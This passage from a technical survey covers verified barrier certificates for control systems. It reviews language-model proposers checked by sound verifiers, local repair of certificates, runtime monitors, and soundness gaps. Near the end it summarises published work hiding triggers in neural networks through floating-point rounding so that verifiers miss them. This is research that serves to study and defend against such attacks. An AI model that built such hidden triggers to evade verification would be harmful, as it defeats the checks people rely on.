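| Ribosome flow | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 14,113 s |

Every sample count equals n + 3K + 1, where n is the number of state variables. Alavi and colleagues prove that the count grows linearly with n, assuming that the number of boxes needed to cover the state space, the initial set and the unsafe set does not depend on n. Their benchmarks don't meet this assumption. In them, a state is unsafe if any one variable is too high, and a single box covering the unsafe states for two variables would have an initial state as its lowest corner. The unsafe set therefore needs at least n boxes, which presumably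 explains the n in the formula. The count is still linear, but the theorem doesn't cover these cases.

### How hard are the large problems?

The two best-known results have very simple certificates. In the traffic model, the densities start at 5 or less and become unsafe above 40. If all 1,000 segments have density 10 and the inflow is at its maximum, the published equations take the first segment to 9.97 and leave the rest at 10. Because the system is monotone, densities that are all at or below 10 stay at or below 10. So B = (largest density) - 10 is a certificate for any number of segments, and a single simulator run proves the step condition.

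The oscillators are even easier, because a controller that does nothing keeps them safe. When all phases are equal, the coupling between them vanishes, so with zero input the phases stay constant. Phases that start at or below π/16 therefore stay there, well below the unsafe level of π/8. More generally, in a monotone system with an upper-closed unsafe set, always applying the lowest allowed input is at least as safe as any other controller.

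The neural network used for B receives the largest state variable directly as a feature. This probably helps explain why it succeeded on the traffic model when two older monotone architectures did not succeed within 12 hours. Fossil 2.0 and a Lipschitz method did not finish even a three-variable population model in that time, but neither exploits monotonicity. The ribosome model is a better test of the method because its rates differ from site to site, so no single threshold works for all sites. The certificate for this model took almost four hours.

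### Embedding other systems

Alavi and colleagues argue that assuming monotonicity loses little generality, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. A standard construction replaces each variable with an upper and a lower bound. If raising a variable lowers the next state, the new upper bound is computed from that variable's lower bound, and the new lower bound from its upper bound.

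These bounds can be very loose. For example, each step of the system x' = 0.6(x - y), y' = 0.6(x + y) turns the state by 45 degrees and brings it 15% closer to the origin. But the upper bound on x' combines the highest x with the lowest y, even if they never occur together. If both variables start with a range of width w, the computed ranges have width 1.2w after one step and about 6w after ten, although every trajectory has spiralled inwards.

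Starting from smaller boxes helps, but their number can grow exponentially with the dimension, which monotonicity was meant to avoid. The method also requires knowing which variables raise the next state and which lower it, and a simulator alone doesn't establish this for every state. All the published experiments use systems that are already monotone. With the embedding, the theory applies very widely, but there is no evidence yet that a non-monotone system with thousands of variables could be certified this way.

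## Certificates proposed by generative and language models

Each neural certificate in the earlier sections comes from a network trained for one system. A large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text, can instead generate a formula for B from the system's equations. Language models make algebra mistakes, but a separate sound verifier rejects every invalid candidate, so a mistake only delays the search. If one proposal in 20 is valid and the attempts are independent, finding a certificate takes 20 checks on average.

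*Formalizing Flag Algebras in Lean* (2026) uses the same division of labour to prove bounds in graph theory, and a wrong certificate only makes the final check fail. But the proposer must not be able to change the problem. If it could shrink the unsafe set or replace a sine with a polynomial, it might produce a correct proof about the wrong system.

### Building problems backwards from their answers

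Ren and Zhao trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, to write certificates for polynomial systems without controllers. Few solved examples exist, so they start with a random polynomial B and construct a system that it certifies:

f = -∇B + S∇B,

where S is a skew-symmetric matrix, meaning that v · Sv = 0 for every vector v. The first term moves the state downhill on B, and the second moves it sideways without changing B. The Lie derivative is therefore -|∇B|², which is never positive. For example, B = x² + y² - 1 and a sideways strength of 3 give ẋ = -2x + 6y, ẏ = -6x - 2y, a spiral into the origin.

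The program puts the initial box around the minimum of B and the unsafe box near a maximum on the edge of the domain. It then stretches, flips and shifts the axes to add variety. This produced 100,000 training problems with two to five state variables.

For a new problem, the model reads the boxes and equations as text and writes one polynomial, with no second attempt. A semidefinite solver then looks for a sum-of-squares proof. The table shows success rates and average times on 1,000 test problems.

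| State variables | Language model | PENBMI (bilinear) | Fossil 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6%, 0.5 s | 54.8%, 1.3 s | 95.2%, 1.3 s |
| 3 | 61.6%, 1.1 s | 38.8%, 3.2 s | 73.9%, 4.1 s |
| 4 | 50.8%, 1.7 s | 24.8%, 38.3 s | 41.7%, 16.8 s |
| 5 | 50.0%, 4.0 s | 27.2%, 55.2 s | 24.3%, 35.0 s |
| All | 61.0%, 1.8 s | 36.4%, 24.5 s | 58.7%, 14.3 s |

Fossil is better in two and three dimensions and the language model in four and five. Some of the certificates counted as the model's failures may be valid, because the check allows only multipliers of degree 2.

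The bigger problem is that the test systems come from the same generator as the training systems, with different random seeds, so the model may have learned to undo this one construction. Ren and Zhao show only one success on a system from the literature, and that system has three variables.

The comparison also omits an obvious alternative. Every test system has a hidden certificate for which -Ḃ is a sum of squares, so it satisfies Prajna and Jadbabaie's convex condition, Ḃ ≤ 0 everywhere. A convex program could therefore search for B directly, without the bilinear problem that PENBMI has to solve. It might still fail if its degree limits were too low, but it would be a much more informative baseline.

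### BarrierBench

*BarrierBench* uses general language models without retraining them. Its 100 systems have one to eight state variables, and 68 of them also need a controller, which the language model generates together with B.

The framework has three parts, called agents. The first looks for a similar solved problem in a database and passes it on as an example. The second proposes a candidate certificate B. The third tests the candidate on 5,000 sampled states and, if it passes, sends it to an SMT solver. If the candidate fails, the next prompt includes the violated conditions and information about the counterexamples. The model first adjusts the coefficients, then the terms, and eventually starts again with a new structure. It tries up to 25 candidates per problem.

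| Model | Single prompt | Full framework |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

Many of the problems are easier than they look. One of the published examples is

x₁' = x₁ + 0.01(-100x₁ - x₂),  x₂' = x₂ + 0.01(x₁ - 100x₂).

This simplifies to x₁' = -0.01x₂ and x₂' = 0.01x₁, so each step brings the state 99% closer to the origin. The certificate is B = x₁² + x₂² - 0.5, which is zero on a circle around the origin.

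In a four-variable example, each variable has its own control input with no numerical limit. A controller could cancel the dynamics and impose ẋ = -x, for which any sphere between the initial and unsafe sets is a certificate. The prompt specifies realistic inputs, but the verifier doesn't enforce this.

The framework also lets the language model influence the check. If a solver can't handle a sine or cosine, the third agent may replace it with a Taylor polynomial. The published method doesn't bound the error this introduces.

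### LLM2Cert

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song et al., 2026) separates the proposal from the check more strictly. Its prompt contains the equations, the sets, any input limits and the exact conditions to meet. The model, gpt-5.6-sol, returns B, a controller if needed, and a short note on why the conditions should hold. Software turns this output into a fixed list of conditions, which the model cannot change.

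The program tests the conditions on 5,000 sampled states and returns up to five violations. If it finds none, SMT solvers get 30 seconds to check each condition. Any condition they can't settle goes to Lean, a proof assistant in which a language model can write the proof, but a small program called the kernel checks every step. The model gets up to six rounds and 15 minutes to find a proof. It can propose up to five candidates per system within 40 minutes.

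One of the worked examples, with the sign of B converted, is

ẋ₁ = x₂ + u₀,  ẋ₂ = -0.3x₁ - 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ - 0.1x₁³ + u₁.

The initial set is a disc of radius 0.6 around the origin, the unsafe set is a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2), and both inputs must stay between -1 and 1. The model proposed B = x₁² + x₂² - 1 with

u₀ = -x₁/(1 + x₁²),  u₁ = -x₂/(1 + x₂²).

The SMT solvers quickly proved the input limits and the signs of B, but the solver cvc5 timed out on the condition on Ḃ, which contains a cosine. Lean accepted the model's third proof, which bounds Ḃ term by term. On the barrier, x₁² + x₂² = 1, so the controller contributes at most -1 to Ḃ. The cosine term is never positive, and the remaining terms add at most 0.7, so Ḃ is at most -0.3.

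The program had not run dReal because dReal needs bounded variables and the state space is the whole plane. But both variables are between -1 and 1 on the barrier, so adding these bounds would not have changed the condition. With so much slack, dReal would probably have proved it easily. Some of Lean's advantage may therefore come from how the program set up the solver queries.

### What the solvers prove and what Lean proves

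Lean proves the general theorems, for example that no trajectory reaches the unsafe set if B meets the barrier conditions. The 81 systems that Cao and colleagues verified had 296 conditions, of which SMT solvers proved 253 and Lean proved 43. Most of the final results therefore depend on both Lean and SMT solvers.

To compare the two, Cao and colleagues reran the checks on the same 81 certificates, with 15 minutes per condition:

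| Verifier | Polynomial systems | Other systems | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers only | 41 of 41 | 18 of 40 | 4 s |
| Lean only | 30 of 41 | 34 of 40 | 579 s |

Lean is useful for systems with sines, exponentials and similar functions. For the polynomial systems, the solvers could prove everything Lean proved, and much faster.

The program rejects proofs with gaps or extra axioms. But *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) notes that, for mathematical conjectures, Lean verifies only the formal statement, which may not match what its author meant.

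### Results on barrier certificates

The test set, DynaCertBench, has 105 problems. Cao and colleagues took 80 from earlier work, made 11 harder versions of existing systems and designed 14 new ones.

| Task | Certificate | Verified | Conditions proved in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | barrier | 45 of 54 | 16 of 138 |
| Invariant set | barrier | 7 of 13 | 3 of 24 |
| Stability | Lyapunov | 21 of 26 | 21 of 93 |
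| Region of attraction | Lyapunov | 8 of 12 | 3 of 41 |

The overall success rates are almost equal, at 52 of 67 for barrier certificates and 29 of 38 for Lyapunov functions. The invariant-set results are little evidence of useful safe regions, because 11 of those 13 problems don't require the set to contain any particular states, so even a tiny set would count as a solution.

Of the 24 failures, ten ran out of time while the model was working on a Lean proof, and six produced no usable candidate in time. Most of the others were caused by technical problems with Lean, and one by a rate limit on the model.

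At least one problem has no solution as posed. Its system is ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁, with initial states where both variables are at most 0 and unsafe states where x₁ > 0. The system is safe because neither variable can increase from these initial states. But the origin is an initial state with unsafe states arbitrarily close to it, so any continuous certificate B must be 0 there. The origin is also an equilibrium, so Ḃ is also 0 there, and the strict condition fails for every B.

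LLM2Cert verified 38 of the 49 systems that Fossil 2.0 supports, while Fossil found certificates for eight. This gap probably exaggerates the difference between the methods. Fossil's own papers supplied 17 of the 80 older problems, and Ren and Zhao got much better results from Fossil by trying ten settings per problem. On eight systems suited to Vertovec and colleagues' bound propagation, LLM2Cert succeeded on seven and bound propagation on four.

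### Does success come from the proposal or the feedback?

On BarrierBench, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 49 problems with its first candidate, helped by the database, and 41 more after at least one failure. Comparing these results with the single-prompt baseline doesn't show how much of the improvement came from feedback, because the baseline had only one attempt. A fair test would also give the model 25 independent attempts without telling it what went wrong.

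In LLM2Cert, 63 of the 81 successes needed no feedback. Some of the other 18 probably needed help only with the proof, as in the cosine example, where the first formula was already valid. Most of the success with this newer model therefore comes from the initial proposal.

The evidence that feedback helps is much better for Lean proofs. Cao and colleagues took 26 conditions whose first proof had failed and let the model try again with different information:

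| Information after a failure | Proofs repaired |
|---|---|
| Only that the proof failed | 1 of 26 |
| Lean's raw error messages | 17 of 26 |
| Sorted errors, with suggested lemmas | 21 of 26 |

All three versions started from the same failed proofs, and the first used the most rounds. Extra attempts therefore don't explain the difference.

The verifier can also be the main obstacle. LLM2Cert solved eight of the ten problems that BarrierBench had left unsolved. One of the ten appears to be this system:

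ẋ₁ = -0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂,  ẋ₂ = -0.4x₂ + 0.15 cos x₁ sin x₃,
ẋ₃ = -0.6x₃ + 0.1 sin x₂ cos x₄,  ẋ₄ = -0.5x₄.

The initial states are within 0.3 of the origin, and the unsafe states are more than 2.5 away. The function B = |x|² - 1, which is zero on the unit sphere, is a certificate. Since |sin z| is at most |z|, the Lie derivative on the sphere is at most -0.25. The formula is easy to guess and the proof is short, but the sines and cosines make the certificate hard to check with the SMT solvers that BarrierBench used.

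### Could the models have seen the answers?

A memorised certificate is still valid if it passes the check, but it gives little evidence of how the model would do on a new system. Most of the older problems in DynaCertBench come from published papers, some of which also include certificates. Cao and colleagues don't test for overlap with the model's training data.

LLM2Cert solved 66 of the 80 older problems (83%), seven of the 11 harder versions (64%) and eight of the 14 new ones (57%). Memorisation could explain this drop, but the new systems are also harder. All 14 have at least five state variables, while only seven of the 80 older ones do. Testing on new systems with the same size and structure as the old ones would distinguish between the two explanations.

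The overlap in BarrierBench is more direct, because its database supplies solutions to similar problems. Cao and colleagues kept only 32 of its 100 systems, mostly because the others were close variants or had dynamics that were too simple. Judging by the labels, the 32 include all ten unsolved problems but only 22 of the 90 solved ones. A score of 90% therefore overstates how many different problems the framework can solve. Cao and colleagues don't report a run of the newer model on all 100 systems.

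### Short formulas instead of neural controllers

None of these experiments includes a controller with several layers. The BarrierBench controllers are short formulas that the language model writes. The closest case in DynaCertBench is a pendulum with the controller u = 20 tanh(-23.3θ - 5.3ω), where θ is the angle and ω its rate of change. This controller is a single tanh unit, and the task is to verify a region of attraction rather than safety.

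A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 20 units already has 501 weights and biases. A language model could hardly simplify the resulting Lie derivative by hand, and a Lean proof would have to bound every unit. The model could instead propose a polynomial B from simulated trajectories, without using the weights, and a bound-propagation verifier could check B against the real network. None of the three projects tested this combination, so their success rates don't yet apply to systems with neural networks in the loop.

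## Repairing a certificate when the surroundings change

A barrier certificate covers one model, one controller and one unsafe set. If someone parks a truck on a robot's route, the unsafe set grows and the old proof no longer applies, even if the robot would have missed the truck. Training a new controller and certificate may take longer than the robot can wait. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues change the existing controller and certificate only near the new obstacle.

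Suppose a vehicle moves one unit to the right at each step without changing y, so x' = x + 1 and y' = y. It starts at x = 0 with y between -1 and 1, and states with |y| ≥ 4 are unsafe. The function B = |y| - 2 is a valid certificate. Then an obstacle appears with x between 10 and 11 and y between 1.5 and 2. The vehicle is still safe, but B no longer proves it because B is at most 0 on the obstacle.

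The method puts a box around the obstacle, called the repair region. By default the box extends beyond the obstacle by twice the obstacle's width on each side, so here it runs from 8 to 13 in x and from 0.5 to 3 in y. Inside the box, a local certificate B_new replaces B, and a local controller may replace the old one. B_new has to meet three conditions:

- B_new ≤ 0 at every state where the system enters the region.
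- B_new > 0 on the new obstacle.
- B_new(x') ≤ λ'·B_new(x) at every other state x in the region, for a fixed λ' between 0 and 1.

In the example, B_new = y - 1.25 works. It is at most -0.25 where the vehicle enters and at least 0.25 on the obstacle, and it doesn't change as the vehicle moves.

### Joining the two proofs

The two certificates must also fit together where trajectories cross the edge of the region. Lv and colleagues allow B_new to be multiplied by a positive constant c, and require that

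- c times the largest B_new just after entry is at most λ times the smallest B just before entry, and
- the largest B just after exit is at most cλ' times the smallest B_new just before exit.

Here λ is the constant in the original certificate's step condition. These conditions are sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. In the example, λ and λ' must both be 1. The entry condition is then -0.25c ≤ -1.5, which requires c ≥ 6, and the exit condition is -1 ≤ -0.75c, which requires c ≤ 4/3. No c satisfies both, even though the vehicle is safe.

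The proof by induction depends only on the signs of the certificates. If B_new is at most 0 whenever the system enters the region and B is at most 0 whenever it leaves, the active certificate is at most 0 at every step, and the system never reaches an unsafe state. Both conditions hold in the example. If the controller inside the region hasn't changed, the exit condition holds automatically, because the old certificate still proves that B stays at most 0.

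### Three stages of repair

Stage I changes only the last layer of a certificate network, as in Chen and colleagues' method. It takes an existing certificate as a template, stretches and shifts the repair region to match the template's region, and searches for new last-layer weights. For a fixed controller, the certificate conditions are linear in these weights, so a linear program can minimise the total violation on a grid, with Lipschitz margins that cover the states in between. If the minimum is zero, the new weights give a valid local certificate.

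Otherwise, Stage II uses the remaining violation as a loss and adjusts the controller by gradient descent. The linear program then finds the best last layer for the adjusted controller, and the two steps repeat until the violation is zero or time runs out. If that fails, Stage III trains a new controller and a new certificate from scratch, but only inside the repair region.

Stage I reuses the template's controller unchanged, so it can succeed only if that controller already avoids the obstacle. In one test that always used the original certificate and its controller as the template, Stage I alone succeeded on six of the 20 obstacles. The original controller therefore apparently already avoided those six.

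### Results on 20 obstacles

The experiments add five obstacles, one after another, to each of four control tasks. From the second obstacle on, each repair uses the certificate from the previous repair as its template.

| Task | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, obstacles 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s (Stage II) | 14–15 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s (Stage II) | 11–54 s |
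| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s (Stage III) | 28–29 s |
| Pendulum | none in 2 h | 932 s (Stage III) | 83–86 s |

All 20 repairs succeeded, 15 in Stage I, three in Stage II and two in Stage III. They took 99 seconds on average, with a median of 29. Full retraining succeeded only on the three first obstacles shown. On those three, repair was 17.3 times faster on average, but the individual speedups were about 22, 26 and 3.5 times, so the average is a poor predictor of the speedup on a new task.

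Much of the speedup comes from retraining locally. When Lv and colleagues timed local retraining on all 20 obstacles, it took between 173 and 715 seconds. On the same three obstacles, it is six to seven times faster than full retraining. Reusing a template then saves a lot of time on later obstacles, where Stage I usually takes less than 15 seconds.

After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% below the original controller's. Some loss is to be expected, since a detour around an obstacle usually takes extra time or energy.

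The size of the repair region also matters. Shrinking the margin around the third obstacle to 0.6 times the default made every stage fail on all four tasks, probably because the controller had too little room to turn away. Enlarging the margin to 1.4 times the default meant that two tasks needed Stage II and the other two needed Stage III.

### What the repair assumes

The method takes the obstacle's position as given. If the perceived position is wrong, the proof covers an obstacle in the wrong place, although enlarging the box can account for a known error bound. The dynamics must be known and Lipschitz continuous. The initial set and the old unsafe set must lie outside the repair region, and the system must not jump directly from one repair region to another. Obstacles close together can be merged into one larger obstacle.

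Repair also requires enough time. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second covers 110 metres during the fastest repair and more than 9 kilometres during the slowest, so it would usually have to stop first or stay away from the region.

The proof also starts from the original initial set. A system in the middle of a run reached its current state under the old controller, and the repaired system might never reach that state. The entry states come from reachability analysis, which normally covers a limited number of steps, but the certificate is meant to cover all future time. For a system outside the region, both problems would be solved if the entry set included every state in the region that the system can enter in one step from a state with B ≤ 0. This larger set would make the local certificate harder to find.

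Shielding, which checks each action during the run and overrides dangerous ones, avoids the initial wait. Over 200 runs, repair took less total computing time in every comparison. If shielding takes about the same computing time in every run, repair's total falls below shielding's after 33 to 180 runs, depending on the task and the number of obstacles. Shielding may well be the better choice for an obstacle that will soon be gone.

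### Checking the certificate during a run

A monitor can skip most of the state space and check a certificate only on the states the system could soon reach. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) compute a set that encloses every state the system could reach in the next few seconds, and run a verifier on that set.

Suppose a car needs 3 seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every 0.1 seconds. Each check has to cover the next 3.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds. The extra 0.2 seconds allow for this check and the next one to finish. A positive result guarantees that the certificate's conditions hold along the trajectory for at least 3 seconds after the next result arrives, so the car can stop if that result is negative.

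This guarantee depends on the model and on known limits on the control input. The monitor treats the controller as a black box, so the verifier must account for every input the controller might choose, not just show that a safe one exists.

The test case was one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control step of 0.1 seconds. The average check took less than 16 milliseconds, even with a 20-second lookahead. However, the theorem requires every check to finish on time, which an average doesn't establish. For one network with eight layers of 16 units, the verifier SEEV had produced no result after two hours, but the monitor found violations of the certificate's conditions during runs.

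Looking further ahead produces more warnings. For that network, the monitor raised a warning in five of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means that some state in the enclosure violates a condition, but the real trajectory might never reach that state. A monitor also can't find a way around an obstacle. It depends on a fail-safe, which may act too late if the system is already close to the barrier.

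A different kind of run-time check uses a certificate already verified for a backup controller. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), the main controller's action goes ahead only if the next state stays in the certified set. Otherwise the backup controller acts. An engineer can therefore replace the main controller without a new proof, but a new obstacle still requires a new certificate.

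### Monitoring without a model

When the dynamics are unknown, a monitor can only compare the certificate with what it observes. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, collect states where a certificate condition appears to fail and retrain the controller and certificate networks on them. For a drone flying among 1,024 others, this raised the share of time spent in safe states from 93.99% to 99.13%. Retraining only on the unsafe states gave 96.61%, so the certificate provided useful extra data. However, the certificate's condition on the Lie derivative still failed about 9% of the time after the repair, so the repaired certificate does not prove that the system is safe.

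Random disturbances can raise the value B of even a valid stochastic certificate, so a single rise is hard to interpret. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, use a monitor that keeps a betting score, which starts at 1. At each step, the monitor multiplies the score by 1 plus a stake times the change in B. If B rises by 0.02 at every step and the stake is 10, the score grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and passes 20 after 17 steps. If B is not expected to rise and the score can't become negative, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 during a run.

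This limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee an alarm before a failure. Suppose a valid certificate allows a 10% chance of failure. A monitor that always raised an alarm before a failure could then raise false alarms in 10% of runs, exceeding a 5% limit. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the certificate is valid either.

### One barrier for many maps

Another way to handle new obstacles is to train a barrier that doesn't depend on a particular map. Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, train one control barrier function in coordinates relative to a single obstacle, such as distance and approach speed. On a new map, the safety filter evaluates the same network once for each obstacle and looks for an input that satisfies all the resulting inequalities. The barrier transfers only between maps for the same vehicle.

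The relative coordinates must contain enough information to determine their own rates of change. For example, a hovering aircraft whose thrust points upward can brake with its engine when it approaches an obstacle from above, but from below it can only cut thrust and let gravity slow it down. A barrier that doesn't receive the direction to the obstacle cannot distinguish these cases. In simulated approaches from below, such a barrier led to collisions in 16 of the 65 cases where braking could have prevented one, compared with five for a barrier that received the direction.

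Bhave and Khound prove that if the coordinates pass this test and the barrier condition holds for one obstacle, it holds for every obstacle on every map. If some information is missing, the check has to cover every value that information could take. The safety guarantee lasts only until the vehicle leaves the checked range of coordinates, and it assumes that a single input can satisfy all the inequalities at once.

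Counting dimensions can show early on that a certificate has too few inputs. A quadrotor has 12 state variables, and a spherical obstacle adds four for its centre and radius. Moving both together, or turning both about the vertical axis, does not affect safety, which removes four and leaves 12 independent quantities. A certificate with only nine inputs satisfied the barrier condition at 70% of sampled hover states near the barrier, while one with all 12 reached 99%.

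The trained barriers are not yet proven. For the two simpler vehicles, bound propagation certified the condition on 97% to 99.6% of sampled boxes, and for the quadrotor the checks covered only individual states. The quadrotor had no collisions in 1,152 runs from rest, but those runs also used an uncertified emergency brake. Without the brake, five of 576 runs ended in a collision.

### From a simple model to a real vehicle

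*On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues, 2026) describes how to transfer a certificate from a simple model to a real vehicle with different dynamics. An engineer designs a control barrier function for the model, such as a point that can accelerate in any direction, and adds a margin that grows with the mismatch between the model and the vehicle. The engineer must also construct a function to measure this mismatch, which can be difficult for complex vehicles.

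The main theorem is wrong as stated. Its proof assumes that every input of the simple model satisfies the barrier condition, but a control barrier function guarantees only that at least one does. The real vehicle may be unable to produce that input.

The paper's quadrotor example shows the problem. Suppose the quadrotor is level, 2 metres from the centre of an obstacle of radius 1 metre, and flying horizontally towards that centre at 0.75 metres per second. With a gain of 1 in the paper's formula, the barrier function, which is at least 0 on the safe side, is exactly 0. The point model could brake at once, but the quadrotor's thrust points straight up, so it has to tilt first. Whatever the controller does, the barrier function falls below 0, at an initial rate of 1.875. The added margin doesn't help, because the quadrotor's position and velocity match those of the point, so the measured mismatch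 is zero.

The simulated quadrotor avoided every obstacle, so the filter can work in practice. To repair the theorem, one could require that, at every relevant state, the real vehicle can reproduce a safe input of the simple model. For a quadrotor, this would probably mean including its tilt in the barrier.

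## Where a verified certificate can still be wrong

A theorem translates safety into conditions on B, software checks those conditions, a computer runs the controller, and the physical system responds. An error at any of these steps can result in a "verified" certificate for an unsafe system.

The theorem behind a certificate can be wrong. Its conditions may use the weak inequality, which accepts B = x³ for an unsafe system, or its proof may ignore that a ReLU has no derivative at its kink. Even when the conditions are correct, an unsound verifier can accept an invalid certificate, which is called a false acceptance. In a false alarm, such as some of dReal's δ-satisfiable answers, the verifier rejects a valid certificate, while a timeout gives no answer.

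*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) counts these outcomes separately for eight program verifiers on 912 questions about C code for neural networks. The table shows the results for four of the verifiers, run without a model of the C maths library.

| Tool | Correct answers | False acceptances | False alarms | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
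| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |

CBMC gave 121 wrong answers, all of them false alarms. PeSCo gave only ten, but all ten were false acceptances, out of 34 proofs. None of the other seven tools made a false acceptance.

### What a semidefinite solver leaves behind

Peruffo and colleagues ran SOSTOOLS on their eight models, with polynomials of degree up to 4. It produced candidate certificates for five models, which they passed to Z3 with a limit of 60 seconds. Z3 confirmed one, refuted one and timed out on three.

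The refuted candidate, for the polynomial model, is the only one the semidefinite solver was clearly wrong to accept. The confirmed candidate is for the switched model whose printed equations probably differ from the ones the program used. All the timeouts were on linear differential equations. Peruffo and colleagues attribute the timeouts to badly scaled coefficients with many decimal places. The candidates' higher degree may also have contributed, because the neural candidates that Z3 verified for the same three models were linear.

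Rounding in the solver can cause false acceptances because it leaves a residual, a polynomial with small coefficients that is the difference between zᵀQz and the target polynomial. Even when the residual is tiny, the target can be negative at some points. For example, (x - 1)² is a square, but (x - 1)² - 10⁻⁸ is negative at x = 1.

*Pre- and Post-Processing Sum-of-Squares Programs in Practice* (Löfberg, 2009) gives a sufficient condition for the certificate to hold despite the residual. Suppose Q has M rows and every coefficient of the residual is at most ε in absolute value. If the smallest eigenvalue of Q is at least Mε, the target polynomial is still a sum of squares.

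This is true because the residual can be written as zᵀRz, where every entry of R is at most ε in absolute value, as long as each monomial in the residual is a product of two entries of z. The absolute values in each row of R add up to at most Mε, so no eigenvalue of R exceeds Mε in absolute value. Therefore Q + R has no negative eigenvalue, and zᵀ(Q + R)z is exactly the target polynomial.

A 3-by-3 matrix with smallest eigenvalue 10⁻⁴ and a residual of 10⁻⁸ passes, because 10⁻⁴ is more than 3 × 10⁻⁸. A Lie derivative of degree 6 in 12 variables needs a matrix with 455 rows, but at the same residual the threshold would still be only about 4.6 × 10⁻⁶. The program must also compute guaranteed bounds on the eigenvalue and the residual, but this takes much less work than a general SMT query. The test might have settled the three cases that timed out for Peruffo and colleagues.

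The size of the residual that the test tolerates depends on the choice of Q. In the earlier example, x⁴ - x² + 1, Q has one free parameter, a. With a = -1, the smallest eigenvalue of Q is 0, so any nonzero residual fails the test. With a = -2/3, the smallest eigenvalue is 1/3, and the test tolerates residuals up to 1/9.

*Strictly feasible sum-of-squares solutions*, a guide to the MATLAB optimisation toolbox YALMIP, therefore recommends asking the solver for a Q whose eigenvalues are all above zero by some margin. This is especially important if the program's setup ensures that Q satisfies the equations exactly but may let it have a slightly negative eigenvalue. A Q with a slightly negative eigenvalue shows only that the polynomial is close to a sum of squares.

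Removing unnecessary monomials also helps, because it reduces M and can reduce the residual. In YALMIP's *Pre- and post-processing sum-of-squares programs*, one polynomial in four variables starts with 365 monomials. Pre-processing reduces these to 137, and post-processing then reduces them to 106 and shrinks the residual by several orders of magnitude.

Another repair is to round Q to exact fractions. Suppose the solver returns a = -0.6667 and a middle entry of 0.3333, but the equations require the middle entry to be -1 - 2a, which is 0.3334. Changing a to -2/3 and the middle entry to 1/3 satisfies the equations exactly, and a program can then use exact arithmetic to confirm that Q is positive semidefinite. Monniaux and Corbineau (2011) look for exact solutions of this kind so that a proof assistant can check them.

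Rounding to fractions also needs slack. For (x - 1)², only one Q is possible, and its smallest eigenvalue is 0, so almost any rounding error invalidates it. Monniaux and Corbineau note that such problems are common and make numerical solvers fail. For polynomials with slack, *Dual Certificates and Efficient Rational Sum-of-Squares Decompositions for Polynomial Optimization* (Davis and Papp, 2021) uses a different kind of certificate, a vector that proves a whole range of polynomials non-negative at once. *Rational Dual Certificates for Weighted Sums-of-Squares Polynomials with Boundable Bit Size* (Davis and Papp, 2023) analyses how large the numerators and denominators in such a vector have to be.

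### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

Most neural network verifiers prove statements about networks that compute with real numbers. Rounding in the verifier's calculations or in the deployed network can invalidate these statements. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and CORA among the tools that assume real arithmetic in both. Researchers have used all three to verify neural certificates.

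The evidence that rounding errors can make a proof false comes from classifiers, where the verifier has to prove that no small change to an input changes its class. Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), found false proofs by searching very close to the boundary between classes. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues hid a trigger in a network from the verifier by exploiting rounding errors in its mixed-integer solver. Bound propagation that rounds every bound outward prevents that attack.

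Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that outward rounding in the verifier is not enough, because the deployed network may add numbers with a different precision or in a different order. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 - 2²⁴ gives 0, while in 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. A unit that computes this sum can switch on hidden behaviour at only one of these precisions. Similarly, the result of adding many small numbers and one huge one can depend on the order of addition, so a unit that computes such a sum can switch on hidden behaviour only for certain orders.

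All eight verifiers tested missed the precision trigger and the hardest of three order triggers. With one of the easier order triggers, a digit classifier on a GPU had 98.11% accuracy when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one at a time. The hardest trigger did not activate in any of the eight environments tested, so for that network the danger is still theoretical.

Murray's results suggest that ordinary networks are much safer than specially constructed ones. The certifier Murray tested computes with exact fractions and has a formal correctness proof, but the proof assumes that the network computes in real arithmetic. A search for false certificates on three ordinary image classifiers found them only for input changes of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ or less, and found none at the usual sizes.

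Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. For 24 of 9,549 certified images, the search now found a nearby image that the network classified differently.

Murray's repair is to bound the rounding error layer by layer. For a ReLU layer without biases, if the input is at most r in size and already has an error of at most D, the output error is at most

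(‖W‖ + κA) · D + κA · r,

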